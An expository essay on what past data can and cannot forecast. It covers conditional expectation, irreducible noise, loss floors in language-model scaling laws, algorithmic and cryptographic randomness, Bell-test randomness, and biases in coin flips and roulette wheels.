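# Limits of predictability in markets and random processes: what past data can and cannot forecast

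## What a forecast from past data is, and the ways it can fail

A forecast from past data is an estimate of a value not yet observed, computed from values already observed. Power companies forecast tomorrow's demand this way, weather services forecast rain, and investors try to forecast prices, with widely varying success. In an R-bloggers post, *Why are some things easier to forecast than others?*, the statistician Rob Hyndman puts the time of tomorrow's sunrise at the easy end of the range and tomorrow's lottery numbers at the hard end. He thinks weather forecasts are amazingly accurate for so complex a system, but that anyone who claims to forecast the stock market deserves scepticism.

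Progress in machine learning has revived the claim that a model with enough training could forecast prices or physical events that people cannot. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came close to this claim in his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), where he conjectured that a learning algorithm on a non-quantum computer can efficiently discover and model "any pattern that can be generated or found in nature". Chicago Booth Review's *Can AI Map Wall Street's Genome?* (2026) is hopeful about markets, suggesting that price movements "often aren't random" and that the newest kinds of model may learn to interpret them. The academic Daniel Bloch disagrees, arguing in *Why AI will never predict financial markets* that AI "will always fall short" there.

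These statements are too incomplete to be true or false. Hassabis's conjecture is about patterns, and knowing a pattern doesn't always let you predict an event. From a few thousand rolls of a fair die, an algorithm can learn that each face comes up one time in six, but this doesn't help it predict the next roll any better than guessing. Bloch's "market movements" include both the direction and the size of tomorrow's price change, which are separate problems. A claim of either kind can be tested once it specifies the target, the lead time, the information set (everything the forecaster knows when making the forecast), and whether anyone will act on the forecast.

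The choice of target alone can reverse a conclusion about the limits of forecasting. Daniel Reeves and co-authors found in 2010 that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, beat simple statistical models of sports results and film takings by only 3 to 6 per cent. Simple models may therefore already capture nearly everything forecastable about such events. Scott Alexander, who discusses the study in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, replies that sports leagues use salary caps and draft systems to keep matches close. In the sports data, the markets improved on a flat guess of 50 per cent by 0.04 points of Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site, improved on that guess by 0.13 points, mostly on geopolitical questions,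 so a limit estimated from sports is a poor guide to how well geopolitical events can be forecast.

Lead time matters because a good forecast of tomorrow's temperature does not imply a good one for the same date next year. Action matters because it can change some of the things we forecast. Carrying an umbrella does not stop the rain, as Brenner (2026) points out in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, but governments react to one another's moves. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Forecasting* (2024) summarises a textbook by Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, which lists this effect among four things that make a quantity easy or hard to forecast. The other three are how well we understand the causes, how much data we have and how closely the future resembles the past. Household electricity demand over the next few days is easy to forecast on all three counts, since temperature drives most of it, companies hold long records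 and people's habits change slowly.

### The best possible forecast

Statisticians treat a record of data as one run of a random process, which is a sequence of quantities $Y_1, Y_2, \dots$ with a joint probability distribution. Calling a process random in this sense does not assume that the world is governed by chance. A sequence in which a fixed formula determines each value from the last is also a random process.

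Write $I_t$ for the information set at time $t$ and $h$ for the lead time. The conditional expectation $f = E[Y_{t+h} \mid I_t]$ is the average of $Y_{t+h}$ over all the ways things could go that agree with $I_t$. It is the best possible forecast, if "best" means smallest mean squared error. To see why, let $g$ be any other forecast that uses the same information. Then

$$E[(Y-g)^2] = E[(Y-f)^2] + E[(f-g)^2].$$

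Expanding the square would normally leave a cross term, but $Y-f$ averages to zero whatever the information happens to be, so the cross term vanishes. The first term on the right does not involve $g$ at all. The second is zero only if $g$ agrees with $f$. (Other ways of scoring have other winners. Under absolute error the best forecast is the conditional median, and a forecaster who has to state probabilities does best with the whole conditional distribution.)

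The forecaster has only one history from which to learn the law of the process, on which $f$ depends. Learning from history works if the process is stationary, meaning that the joint law of any stretch of values is the same wherever the stretch begins. How often something followed a given situation in the past is then a fair guide to how often it will follow now. Many real series are nonstationary in harmless ways. Temperature, for instance, has a yearly cycle, which forecasters subtract first. Other kinds of nonstationarity lead to wrong forecasts. Brenner recalls that CIA analysts in 1962 wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles in Cuba, reasoning that it had never done anything like that before. More years of the same history would have made them more confident in that conclusion.

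### Three sources of error

The finance researchers Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, write the outcome as a predictable part plus noise, $y_{t+1} = f_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$. If $\hat f_t$ is the forecast of a model trained on past data, its expected squared error on new data is

$$E[(y_{t+1}-\hat f_t)^2] = E[(f_t-\hat f_t)^2] + \sigma_\varepsilon^2,$$

which is the identity above with the trained model in the place of $g$. The last term, the variance of the noise, is the irreducible noise: no function of the given information set can predict it. Chen and colleagues call the other term estimation error. It is worth cutting that term once more, because it mixes two faults with different cures. Let $f^\circ$ be the best rule that the model is able to express. The gap between $f$ and $f^\circ$ is the error of a model too simple for the rule. The gap between $f^\circ$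 and $\hat f$ is estimation error in the narrow sense, and it arises because someone had to learn the rule from a finite sample. For linear regressions the two squared gaps simply add up.

A model that is too simple can fail completely even with perfect data. Suppose a crop does best with moderate rain, and its yield falls equally on either side of the ideal. If dry years are as common as equally wet ones, the best straight line through yield against rainfall is flat. With a million seasons of records, we could estimate that line very precisely, but it would still forecast the average yield every year, whatever the rainfall.

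Forecasters usually report their error as an $R^2$. Out-of-sample $R^2$ is one minus the ratio of the model's squared error to that of a simple benchmark, such as the long-run average, on data the model did not learn from. It is negative if the model does worse than the benchmark. Population $R^2$ is the score of a forecaster who knew $f$ and used the same information. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* calls it infeasible because nobody knows $f$. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) argues that in social systems, richer data and better models can raise the score a good deal, but even the best real model will almost certainly stay below the theoretical limit.

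A trained model can score worse than a constant forecast even when the outcome is partly predictable and the model has the right form. Suppose the outcome averages zero, its predictable part has variance 1 and its noise has variance 99. Always forecasting zero gives an expected squared error of 100. Forecasting with the true rule gives 99, so the population $R^2$ is $1 - 99/100$, or 1 per cent. If estimation error adds 2 to a trained model's expected squared error, the total is $99 + 2 = 101$ and the out-of-sample $R^2$ is minus 1 per cent.

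An estimation error of 2 is not large here. In ordinary regression with $P$ predictors and $T$ observations, estimation error is roughly $\sigma_\varepsilon^2 P/T$ when $P$ is much smaller than $T$. Ten predictors and 495 observations give $99 \times 10/495 = 2$. With monthly data, 495 observations cover 41 years, and the model would need more than 82 years of data just to forecast as well as the constant.

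So a negative score does not prove the signal absent. It does not show that there is one, either. Take pure noise with variance 100 and a model with estimation error 1: the total is 101 again, and the $R^2$ is minus 1 per cent again. To tell such cases apart, Chen and colleagues derive a lower bound on the population $R^2$:

$$R^2_* \ge \frac{R^2_{OOS} + \hat{\mathcal L}}{1 + \hat{\mathcal L}}.$$

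Here $\hat{\mathcal L}$ measures how strongly the model's forecasts pick up the noise in its training data. For linear models it depends only on the predictors, so a researcher can compute it without looking at the outcome. In the regression example it is about $10/495$, and the bound is exactly 1 per cent. In the pure-noise example it is $1/100$, and the bound is zero. The result holds for large samples and assumes that the noise has the same distribution in every period and is independent over time. Real price data fit these assumptions poorly. Chen and colleagues apply the result to US stock returns.

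The arithmetic also shows that optimists and skeptics about market forecasting can both be nearly right. If price changes have a population $R^2$ of 1 per cent, they "aren't random" in the Booth Review's sense, but almost any forecast of a single change will look like a failure.

More data lowers estimation error, provided that the old observations follow the same law as the new ones. More computing lets the modeller fit a richer family of rules, which reduces the error from using too simple a model but can raise estimation error, since there is more to estimate from the same sample. Neither more data nor more computing lowers $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Only new kinds of information can do that, but adding predictors also adds estimation error. In the regression above, each added predictor that carries no signal requires about a hundred more months of data to offset the estimation error it adds.

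### The floor in scaling laws

These terms are best documented in language models, because developers have trained the same kind of model at many sizes and on many amounts of text. A language model makes a forecast by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The usual score is cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would have a positive loss, equal to the entropy of the next token given the text so far. This entropy plays the same role as noise variance does under squared error.

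In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted the loss with a smooth power law in the number of parameters and the amount of training text. As Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, set it out, the formula had no constant in it, so that unlimited size and data would bring the loss to zero. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used a different form in 2022, now known as the Chinchilla law:

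$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

with $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The $N$ term shrinks as the family of rules gets richer, the $D$ term shrinks as the sample grows, and $E$ stays put. A pure power law is therefore a fair approximation only well above the floor, as *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) notes, and near it the curve has to flatten. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proposes a variant in which only the larger of the two shrinking terms counts. On that version there is no point in growing the model far beyond the data, or the reverse.

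Barkeshli and colleagues refitted results from six Pythia models, a public series of language models trained on the same text. Leaving out the constant $E$ cut the estimated exponent nearly in half and made the fit almost ten times worse.

They also built a case in which the lowest achievable loss is known. They trained small models on random walks over a network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, where the walker moves at each step to a neighbouring point chosen with equal probability. A point has about 13 neighbours, so someone with the complete map would still face a little under four bits of uncertainty about every step. The models' loss fell along a power law towards a constant. Barkeshli and colleagues derive that, for the simple method of counting past steps, this constant is the entropy of the walk. Training can teach a model the map but not which neighbour the walker will choose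 next, because that choice is random and does not depend on earlier steps.

With real text nobody has the map, so $E$ has to be extrapolated. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) puts it at about 0.593 bits per byte of text, against 0.638 for the best model in its comparison, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base. If that estimate is right, only about 7 per cent of that model's loss could still be removed. There is good reason to doubt the estimate. In *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, Ignatov (2026) fitted the one-resource version of the formula to simulated curves whose true floor was zero, laid out like a typical curve among 117 from published work. Depending on the shape of the simulated curve, the fit attributed anywhere from 1 to 98 per cent of the error to a floor. The median share in the published curves was 96 per cent,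 which a curve with no floor can also produce. The mathematics implies that a floor exists, but a fitted value for it is weak evidence about how much remains to learn.

### Irreducible for whom?

Irreducible noise is the variance of the outcome that remains, on average, after the forecaster has used everything in the information set $I_t$, so it depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, with heads scored as 1 and tails as 0. Before the toss, the best forecast is 0.5, and its expected squared error is 0.25. If the person covers the coin with a hand after it lands, the outcome is fixed, but the best forecast and its expected error stay the same for everyone who hasn't seen it. When the person lifts the hand, the error drops to zero. Adding information can lower the average remaining variance but never raise it.

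The same holds for text. Barkeshli and colleagues estimate a floor of 5.40 for a language in which each token depends only on the one before, with probabilities counted from real text. That is roughly the uncertainty of a reader who sees only the previous token. For the real text, with more of the past in view, they estimate 3.18. Both numbers come from fits to small models, so Ignatov's warning applies. The theory in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* divides its floor into a part that disappears when the model receives more context and a "subjective" part that remains. Larger models and more training text reduce neither part.

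In 1962, American analysts were uncertain whether there were Soviet missiles in Cuba, although the answer was already fixed, like that of a coin that has landed but is still covered. The United States had flown no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days, so the analysts had no photographs from that period. One photograph would have resolved their uncertainty better than any improved model of Soviet habits.

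In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny the claim about trained models. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that the inherent randomness of these events makes the "irreducible error" high, and that human performance is already close to the limit. Their argument needs two premises. The first, which few would dispute, is that the noise is large given the information forecasters have. The second is that trained people have already reduced the rest of the error to nearly zero using that same information. The second premise is an empirical matter that the size of the noise does not settle. Alexander accepts that some things are unpredictable even in principle, but still puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that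 AI forecasters will end up far ahead of the best humans.

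## What it means for a sequence to be random

A sequence can be random in several senses, which do not always go together. Chance may determine each value. The finished sequence may have no pattern that any program could exploit. A sequence produced by a fixed rule may still look random to anyone with limited computing time. In quantum physics, random events are ones for which physicists know no earlier cause.

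Four sequences that look equally patternless help distinguish these properties: the digits of π; the output of a linear congruential generator, a simple formula that computers use to imitate chance; the output of a cryptographic generator, which banks and websites use to make secret keys; and the clicks of a Geiger counter beside a radioactive sample.

### Chance processes and the entropy rate

Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, measures uncertainty about a quantity $X$ in bits: $H(X) = E[\log_2 1/P(X)]$. A fair coin toss has one bit and a certain event has none. The entropy rate of a stationary process is the average uncertainty that remains about the next value once the whole past is known:

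$$h = \lim_{n\to\infty} H(Y_{n+1} \mid Y_1, \dots, Y_n).$$

A forecaster who sees only the past cannot get an average log loss below the entropy rate $h$, however good the model. The lowest loss a language model can reach is a limit of this kind. Tosses of a fair coin have an entropy rate of one bit per toss, the highest possible with two outcomes.

The Geiger counter has a positive entropy rate. In quantum mechanics, an atom has the same chance of decaying in the next second whatever its age, so past clicks from a long-lived sample don't help predict when the next one will come. To turn the clicks into fair coin flips, one can divide time into slots 0.69 times as long as the average gap between clicks, and write 1 for a slot with at least one click and 0 for an empty slot. Each digit is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the others.

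The other three examples have an entropy rate of zero. The digits of π are completely determined. A generator starts from a seed, a short random number, and computes everything else from it. If the seed has 128 bits, then a million outputs contain at most 128 bits of uncertainty in total, so the average per output shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer.

This definition assumes a forecaster who knows the probability law of the process and has unlimited computing power, which no real forecaster has. It also applies to processes, so we cannot use it to decide whether a particular sequence is random.

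### Random sequences and betting strategies

A fair coin produces a hundred heads in a row with probability $2^{-100}$, the same as any other sequence of a hundred tosses, yet the run of heads looks suspicious. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (Bienvenu and Shen, 2009) traces how mathematicians came to explain why some sequences look random and others don't. In 1919 Richard von Mises proposed that a sequence is random if the frequency of heads settles to a limit and that limit stays the same in any subsequence picked out by a rule that looks only at earlier tosses. The sequence 010101… fails because picking every second digit gives only ones. Von Mises had to restrict the rules, since some conceivable rule always happens to pick only the heads. Abraham Wald showed that random sequences exist for any countable list of rules, and in 1940 Alonzo Church chose the rules that a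 computer program could carry out.

Jean Ville thought the condition too weak and replaced the selection rules with a casino. A gambler starts with a dollar and bets any part of it on each toss at even odds, without going into debt. If $m(x)$ is the gambler's capital after the tosses $x$, even odds mean that

$$m(x) = \frac{m(x0) + m(x1)}{2}.$$

Ville called such a function a martingale. The word now also covers any series whose expected next value, given the information set, equals its present value. The gambler's capital on a fair coin is one example. The strategy wins against a sequence if the capital grows past every bound. On a fair coin, the chance of turning one dollar into $C$ dollars in any number of tosses fixed in advance is at most $1/C$.

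To show that betting strategies can detect patterns that selection rules miss, Ville constructed a sequence that satisfies von Mises's condition for a countable list of rules but never has more ones than zeros up to any point. A gambler who knows this can get rich. If the lead of the zeros grows without limit, betting a fixed amount on zero each time is enough, because the profit is proportional to the lead and never goes negative. Otherwise, the lead keeps returning to some value and eventually stops falling below it. From then on, whenever the lead is at that value, the next digit has to be a zero, so the gambler can bet on it without risk. The gambler doesn't know which case holds or what the value is, but can list the possibilities and divide the starting dollar among strategies for all of them.

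In the 1960s Andrei Kolmogorov and others approached randomness through compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. In *Key developments in algorithmic randomness*, Franklin and Porter (2020) compare a string of 50,000 ones with 50,000 tosses of a fair coin. A very short program prints the ones, but a program for the tosses almost certainly has to contain most of them. Nearly all strings are similarly hard to compress. There are fewer than $2^{n-c}$ programs shorter than $n-c$ bits, so fewer than one $n$-bit string in $2^c$ can be shortened by more than $c$ bits. For $c = 10$ that is less than one in a thousand.

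A string's complexity depends on the programming language, though only up to a constant, so there is no sharp line between random and non-random strings of finite length. Per Martin-Löf drew one for infinite sequences using statistical tests. A test is a computable list of ever smaller sets of sequences, where fair coin flips produce a sequence in the $i$th set with probability at most $2^{-i}$. A sequence fails the test if it is in every set on the list, and it is random if it passes every test. Leonid Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr proved that these are exactly the sequences whose beginnings cannot be compressed by more than some constant. Schnorr also proved that a sequence is random if and only if no effective betting strategy can win unlimited money on it.

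"Effective" here means that a program can approximate the gambler's capital from below, though there may be no way to tell when the approximation has reached the true value. Schnorr considered this too broad and proposed a definition that admits only strategies whose capital a program can compute outright. Under either definition, the theorem covers every forecasting rule that can be written as a program, including every trained model.

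A fair coin produces a Martin-Löf random sequence with probability 1, and so do the Geiger counter's slots. The digits of π are not Martin-Löf random, because a short program computes them. A gambler who uses that program to predict the binary digits, betting everything at even odds each time, turns a dollar into more than a million after 20 digits.

The output of a cryptographic generator also fails this test, though the winning strategy takes more computation. If the seed has 128 bits, the gambler divides the dollar into $2^{128}$ equal parts, one for each possible seed, and bets each part on the digits its seed would produce. Nearly all the parts are soon lost, but the part with the right seed doubles every time. After 128 digits it is worth a dollar again, and from then on the gambler's capital doubles with every digit. The strategy is impractical, because a machine that tried a billion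 billion seeds per second would need more than ten trillion years to work out the first bet.

It is also easier to prove that a string is compressible than that it is random, because one short program that outputs the string is enough. Gregory Chaitin proved that every formal system of the usual kind has a constant $L$ such that no specific string can be proved within the system to have complexity above $L$. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, put $L$ at a few thousand bits or less on typical machines. So mathematicians know that nearly all long strings are random, but they cannot prove that any particular one is.

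### Pseudorandomness

Sequences used in cryptography only need to look random to opponents with limited computing time. Cryptographers call a generator pseudorandom if it stretches a short random seed into a longer output that no feasible algorithm can tell apart from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. An algorithm is feasible if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed length.

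In 1982 Andrew Yao showed that an equivalent condition is the next-bit test: given the bits so far, but not the seed, no feasible algorithm predicts the next bit noticeably better than guessing. An algorithm that predicts the next bit can distinguish the output from coin tosses by counting how often its predictions are correct. Conversely, suppose that some algorithm can distinguish the output from coin tosses. If we replace the output's bits with coin tosses one at a time, starting from the end, the algorithm's behaviour must change at some position, and its answers there carry information about the next bit.

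A linear congruential generator fails this test badly. It computes each number from the last by

$$x_{t+1} = (a x_t + c) \bmod m,$$

where "mod $m$" means the remainder after division by $m$. Suppose that $m$ is 11 and the first three outputs are 2, 6 and 1. The steps between them are 4 and −5, and −5 is the same as 6 modulo 11. Since $a$ times the first step must equal the next one, $4a = 6 \pmod{11}$, which gives $a = 7$. Then $c = 6 - 14 = -8$, which is 3 modulo 11. The next output must be $7 \times 1 + 3 = 10$, and the forecaster is right from then on.

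Trained models can find this sort of structure without being given the formula. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on sequences from many such generators. For a fixed modulus of up to $2^{32}$, the models could forecast sequences with values of $a$ and $c$ that they had never seen. When $m$ is a power of two and the generator has its longest possible cycle, the lowest binary digit of the output repeats every 2 steps, the next every 4, the next every 8, and so on. The models learned to look back by these distances and copy the digits that repeat, so their accuracy jumped at positions 2, 4, 8 and later powers of two in the sequence.

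Permuted congruential generators, one of which is the default in the programming library NumPy, are harder to predict because they scramble the hidden number and output only part of it. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) reports over 90 per cent accuracy on scaled-down versions with a modulus $m$ of up to $2^{22}$. A model had to see about $\tfrac12\sqrt m$ outputs before it forecast well. NumPy's version has a modulus of $2^{128}$, so if that rule held at that size, a model would have to see about nine billion billion outputs. Above $2^{20}$, training from scratch made almost no progress within the budget, and training succeeded only when it started from a model that had learned a smaller modulus. A failed training run is therefore weak evidence that a sequence has no structure to learn.

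Cryptographic generators are designed so that no feasible algorithm can find such structure in their output. A common design encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3, … with the seed as the key, so anyone who has the seed can compute every bit. Without the seed, training a model on past output doesn't help. If a feasible training procedure could produce a model that forecast the next bit well, then training the model and running it would together be a feasible algorithm for predicting the next bit, which the definition rules out. This holds for any architecture and however much output the model reads. A process can therefore follow a short, simple, fully deterministic rule and still be infeasible to forecast from its past.

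Finzi and colleagues measure the gap between a sequence's Shannon entropy and its entropy for an observer with limited computing power. If a pseudorandom generator stretches a 128-bit seed into a million bits, the Shannon entropy of the output is 128 bits. For an observer with feasible computing power, the entropy is almost the full million bits, so a model can learn almost nothing from the output.

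All this rests on the unproved assumption that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. If they exist, Hassabis's conjecture about what learning algorithms can model fails for patterns that people generate with a cipher and a secret key. It could still hold for patterns in nature, since nothing suggests that natural patterns are encrypted. Even if one-way functions exist, a particular cipher may have a flaw that somebody will find.

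### Quantum randomness

Some hidden detail inside the atom might determine when it decays, as a seed determines the output of a pseudorandom generator. Quantum mechanics includes no such detail, but the theory might be incomplete. In 1964 John Bell found a way to test a large class of theories with hidden details by experiment.

In the most common version, a source sends one particle of an entangled pair to each of two distant stations. Each station measures its particle in one of two ways and gets +1 or −1. Suppose that the results were fixed in advance: $A$ or $A'$ at one station, depending on its setting, and $B$ or $B'$ at the other. Then

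$$A(B + B') + A'(B - B') = \pm 2,$$

because one of the brackets is always zero and the other is 2 or −2. The average over many pairs cannot exceed 2. Quantum mechanics allows up to $2\sqrt2$, about 2.83, as *Device-independent Shannon entropy certification* (2025) sets out, and experiments do exceed 2.

The argument assumes that a result at one station does not depend on the setting at the other, and that the source is independent of the settings. Bierhorst and Shalm (2017) conclude in *Experimentally Generated Random Numbers Certified by the Impossibility of Superluminal Signaling* that no theory can predict the outcomes if it allows independent measurement choices and forbids signals faster than light. This does not refute determinism. David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics is deterministic and agrees with the experiments because it allows distant particles to influence one another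 instantly. The conclusion also would not apply to a theory in which the particles and the settings share a common cause.

Even in a deterministic world, though, nobody could use the hidden details to forecast the outputs unless signals could travel faster than light. If someone had a table of what each station would output for every combination of settings, some entries for one station would have to depend on the setting at the other, because the average exceeds 2. By watching the results at the first station, the table's owner could then work out the distant setting before a light signal could arrive from there.

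*Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes a public beacon in Colorado that generates random numbers by sending entangled photons to stations 110 metres apart. Each station chooses its measurement setting while the photons are in flight and records its result before a light signal could bring it the other station's choice. A run of 15 million trials takes about a minute. On average, the experiment took about 11 seconds, or 2.7 million trials, to collect the 820 certified bits from which the beacon makes 512 uniform ones. Over the first 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 attempts succeeded, and most failures came from software errors.

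This seems circular, because a Bell test itself needs random settings. *Device-Independent Randomness Amplification* (Kulikov and Storz, 2024) demonstrates a partial solution, an experiment that still needs a physical source of imperfect randomness but turns its output into better randomness.

Other recent certificates rely on assumptions about which computations are hard, much as pseudorandom generators do, instead of on distance. Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, sent random circuits over the internet to a quantum computer with 56 qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. Answers came back in about two seconds on average, while the Frontier supercomputer would have needed about 100 seconds to simulate a circuit. Supercomputers then checked a sample of the answers. The 30,010 answers contained about 1.7 million raw bits,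 and the team certified 71,313 of them. The certificate holds only against cheats who use a limited set of strategies and have no better way of simulating the circuits. *Randomness Certification from Statistically Hiding Commitments* (2026) belongs to a line of work that lets an ordinary computer certify a single quantum device, provided that the device cannot break certain ciphers.

Confidence that a Geiger counter's clicks are unpredictable comes from quantum mechanics and from trust in the detector, since an ordinary counter does not perform a Bell test. With that caveat, the four examples compare as follows.

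| Source | Entropy rate | Algorithmically random | Passes the next-bit test | Quantum | What a forecaster needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits of π | Zero | No | No | No | The formula |
| Linear congruential generator | Zero | No | No | No | A few outputs |
| Cryptographic generator | Zero | No | Yes, if one-way functions exist | No | The seed |
| Radioactive decay | Positive | Yes, with probability 1 | Yes | Yes | Nothing obtainable, if quantum mechanics is right |

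### Coins and roulette wheels

Coins and roulette wheels obey Newton's laws, so their randomness depends on what the forecaster has measured. The statistician Persi Diaconis had engineers build a mechanical coin flipper and found that a coin launched in exactly the same way lands the same way, as Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004) reports. Human flips vary in speed, height and angle. A fast-spinning coin turns over many times, so a small difference in the launch can change which side lands up. Joseph Keller proved that an idealised coin becomes exactly fair only in the limit of infinite vertical speed and spin, according to Physics Today (2011).

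In 2007 Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery added wobble to the model. When a coin wobbles, an arrow sticking straight out of the side that started on top would trace a circle in the air. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains that this circle is usually tipped towards the starting side. The coin spends more of its flight with that side up, so it lands on it slightly more often. From measurements of real flips, the three predicted that a coin has about a 51 per cent chance of landing on the side it started on.

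Su, in *Are Coins Fair?*, estimates that it takes about 250,000 tosses to tell a 51 per cent chance from a 50 per cent chance. That is cautious, since the one-point gap is already four standard errors after 40,000 tosses. But results differ between people, so a few flippers make a poor test. In an earlier experiment, two students made 20,000 flips each, and the coin landed on its starting side 51.2 per cent of the time for one and 50.1 per cent for the other.

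In *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) had 48 people make 350,757 flips with 44 kinds of coin. The coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 50.6 to 50.9. They came up heads 50.0 per cent of the time. Individual same-side rates ranged from 48.7 to 60.1 per cent, and the bias shrank with practice, nearly vanishing after about 10,000 flips. The flippers knew the hypothesis, so some could have influenced the result, but they filmed their sessions and an audit found nothing suspicious. Without the four people with the highest rates, the estimate is still 50.6 per cent.

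The extra measurement here is which side of the coin faces up before the flip. Knowing it lowers the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.24994, a population $R^2$ of about 0.02 per cent. Yet Bartoš and colleagues calculate that someone who knew the starting side and bet a dollar at even odds on each of 1,000 tosses would win 19 dollars on average. A casino makes 5 dollars on comparable blackjack bets against the best possible player.

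Sometimes a forecaster doesn't even need to look at the coin before the flip. In the experiment, each flip started from the side on which the last one had landed, so the record of past results already showed the starting side. The entropy rate of that record is about 0.9998 bits per flip instead of one. If the flippers had chosen the starting side at random each time, the same coins, flipped the same way, would have produced a sequence that nobody could forecast from its past.

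Bettors can measure more in roulette, because casinos traditionally accept bets while the ball is still rolling. A random bet on a European wheel, which has 37 pockets and pays 35 to 1 on a single number, loses 2.7 per cent of the stake on average. In *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, Small and Tse (2012) use the fact that on a level wheel the ball always leaves the rim at the same speed. They use the positions, speeds and decelerations of the ball and wheel to calculate which part of the wheel will be under the ball when it drops onto the metal deflectors. They treat the bouncing after that as chance.

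Using only a hand-operated timer, Small and Tse predicted the correct half of the wheel in 13 of 22 spins, which would mean an average profit of 18 per cent. The trial was very small, and a random bettor would do at least as well about 22 per cent of the time, higher than the 15 per cent that Small and Tse give. They then recorded 700 spins with a camera above the wheel. The ball landed in the predicted pocket more often than chance would explain at the 99 per cent level. Seven of the 37 pockets fell outside the 90 per cent band, where luck alone would put about 4. The measurements clearly contain some information about where the ball will land, but its bouncing destroys most of it.

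Edward Thorp had earlier found that a tilt of 0.2 degrees is enough to make a roulette ball avoid part of the rim, and that about a third of the Las Vegas wheels he studied had such a tilt. He claimed an expected profit of 15 per cent on those wheels, and 44 per cent with a pocket-sized computer.

Past results alone can also be enough to predict a roulette wheel better than chance if the wheel is faulty. According to one version of an often-told story, an English mechanic named Jagger went to Monte Carlo in 1873 with six assistants, who wrote down every result at six tables for five weeks. Jagger found a consistent bias in each wheel and won until the casino moved the wheels between tables, which made his records misleading. He identified the wheels by their marks and began winning again, until the casino began rearranging the wheels' parts.

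Henri Poincaré had used a roulette-like wheel to illustrate how a tiny change in a cause can have a large effect, an idea that became central to the theory of chaos. He assumed that nobody could measure the push precisely enough to predict the result. The gamblers had an advantage because they measured the ball after the push, when much of the uncertainty was gone.

### Chance or ignorance?

Uncertainty about a coin in the air may come from chance or from ignorance. Statisticians call the first kind aleatoric and the second epistemic. *JUCAL* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that someone who knew the true probabilities would still face. This is the irreducible noise for a given information set. Epistemic uncertainty includes estimation error and shrinks with more data.

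The engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen argued in 2009 that whether an uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model. It is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it and aleatoric if not. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that the uncertainty in a coin toss is usually considered aleatoric, but becomes epistemic once we think of measuring the coin's physical state. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same point about noise in general, since a richer model may reveal structure in what a simpler model treats as noise.

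*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) goes further and calls the distinction a decision about where to stop refining, "not a property of the world". That is right about coins and roulette wheels but doubtful about Bell experiments. If faster-than-light signals are impossible and the measurement settings are independent, no refinement a forecaster could make would predict the results, and this is a fact about the world. *It's all in your head* (2026) treats every probability as a person's degree of belief, even where the uncertainty comes from chance, and this position is compatible with the quantum case.

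Other critics think that two categories are too few. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the same pair of words for many different concepts. The cryptographic generator supports this criticism. The seed determines its next bit, so uncertainty about that bit should be epistemic. But no feasible amount of past output reduces the uncertainty, and only aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible.

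*The frame problem in quantitative practice* adds a category for doubt about whether the analyst has chosen the right variables. For example, Karl Pearson tossed a coin 24,000 times around 1900 and John Kerrich made 10,000 tosses in the 1940s, but neither series can be used to test for the same-side bias, because nobody recorded which side started on top. More tosses without that record would not have helped.

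It may also be impossible to measure the two parts separately. An estimate of aleatoric uncertainty that captured only noise should not help to spot inputs unlike the training data. *Position* (2025), a paper about uncertainty in language-model agents, reports experiments in which aleatoric estimates spotted these inputs about as well as epistemic ones did. The epistemic estimates were as good as the aleatoric ones at predicting disagreement between human labellers, which is a kind of noise. *Position* concludes that an exact split is impossible. This is consistent with the identity in which expected squared error is the sum of noise and the model's error, because the identity uses the true forecast and the true noise variance, which nobody knows.

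Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still thought it useful to distinguish chance from ignorance. When forecasts of many events depend on the same missing knowledge, their errors are correlated, while independent chance errors tend to cancel. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) likewise warns that methods designed for randomness may represent missing knowledge badly.

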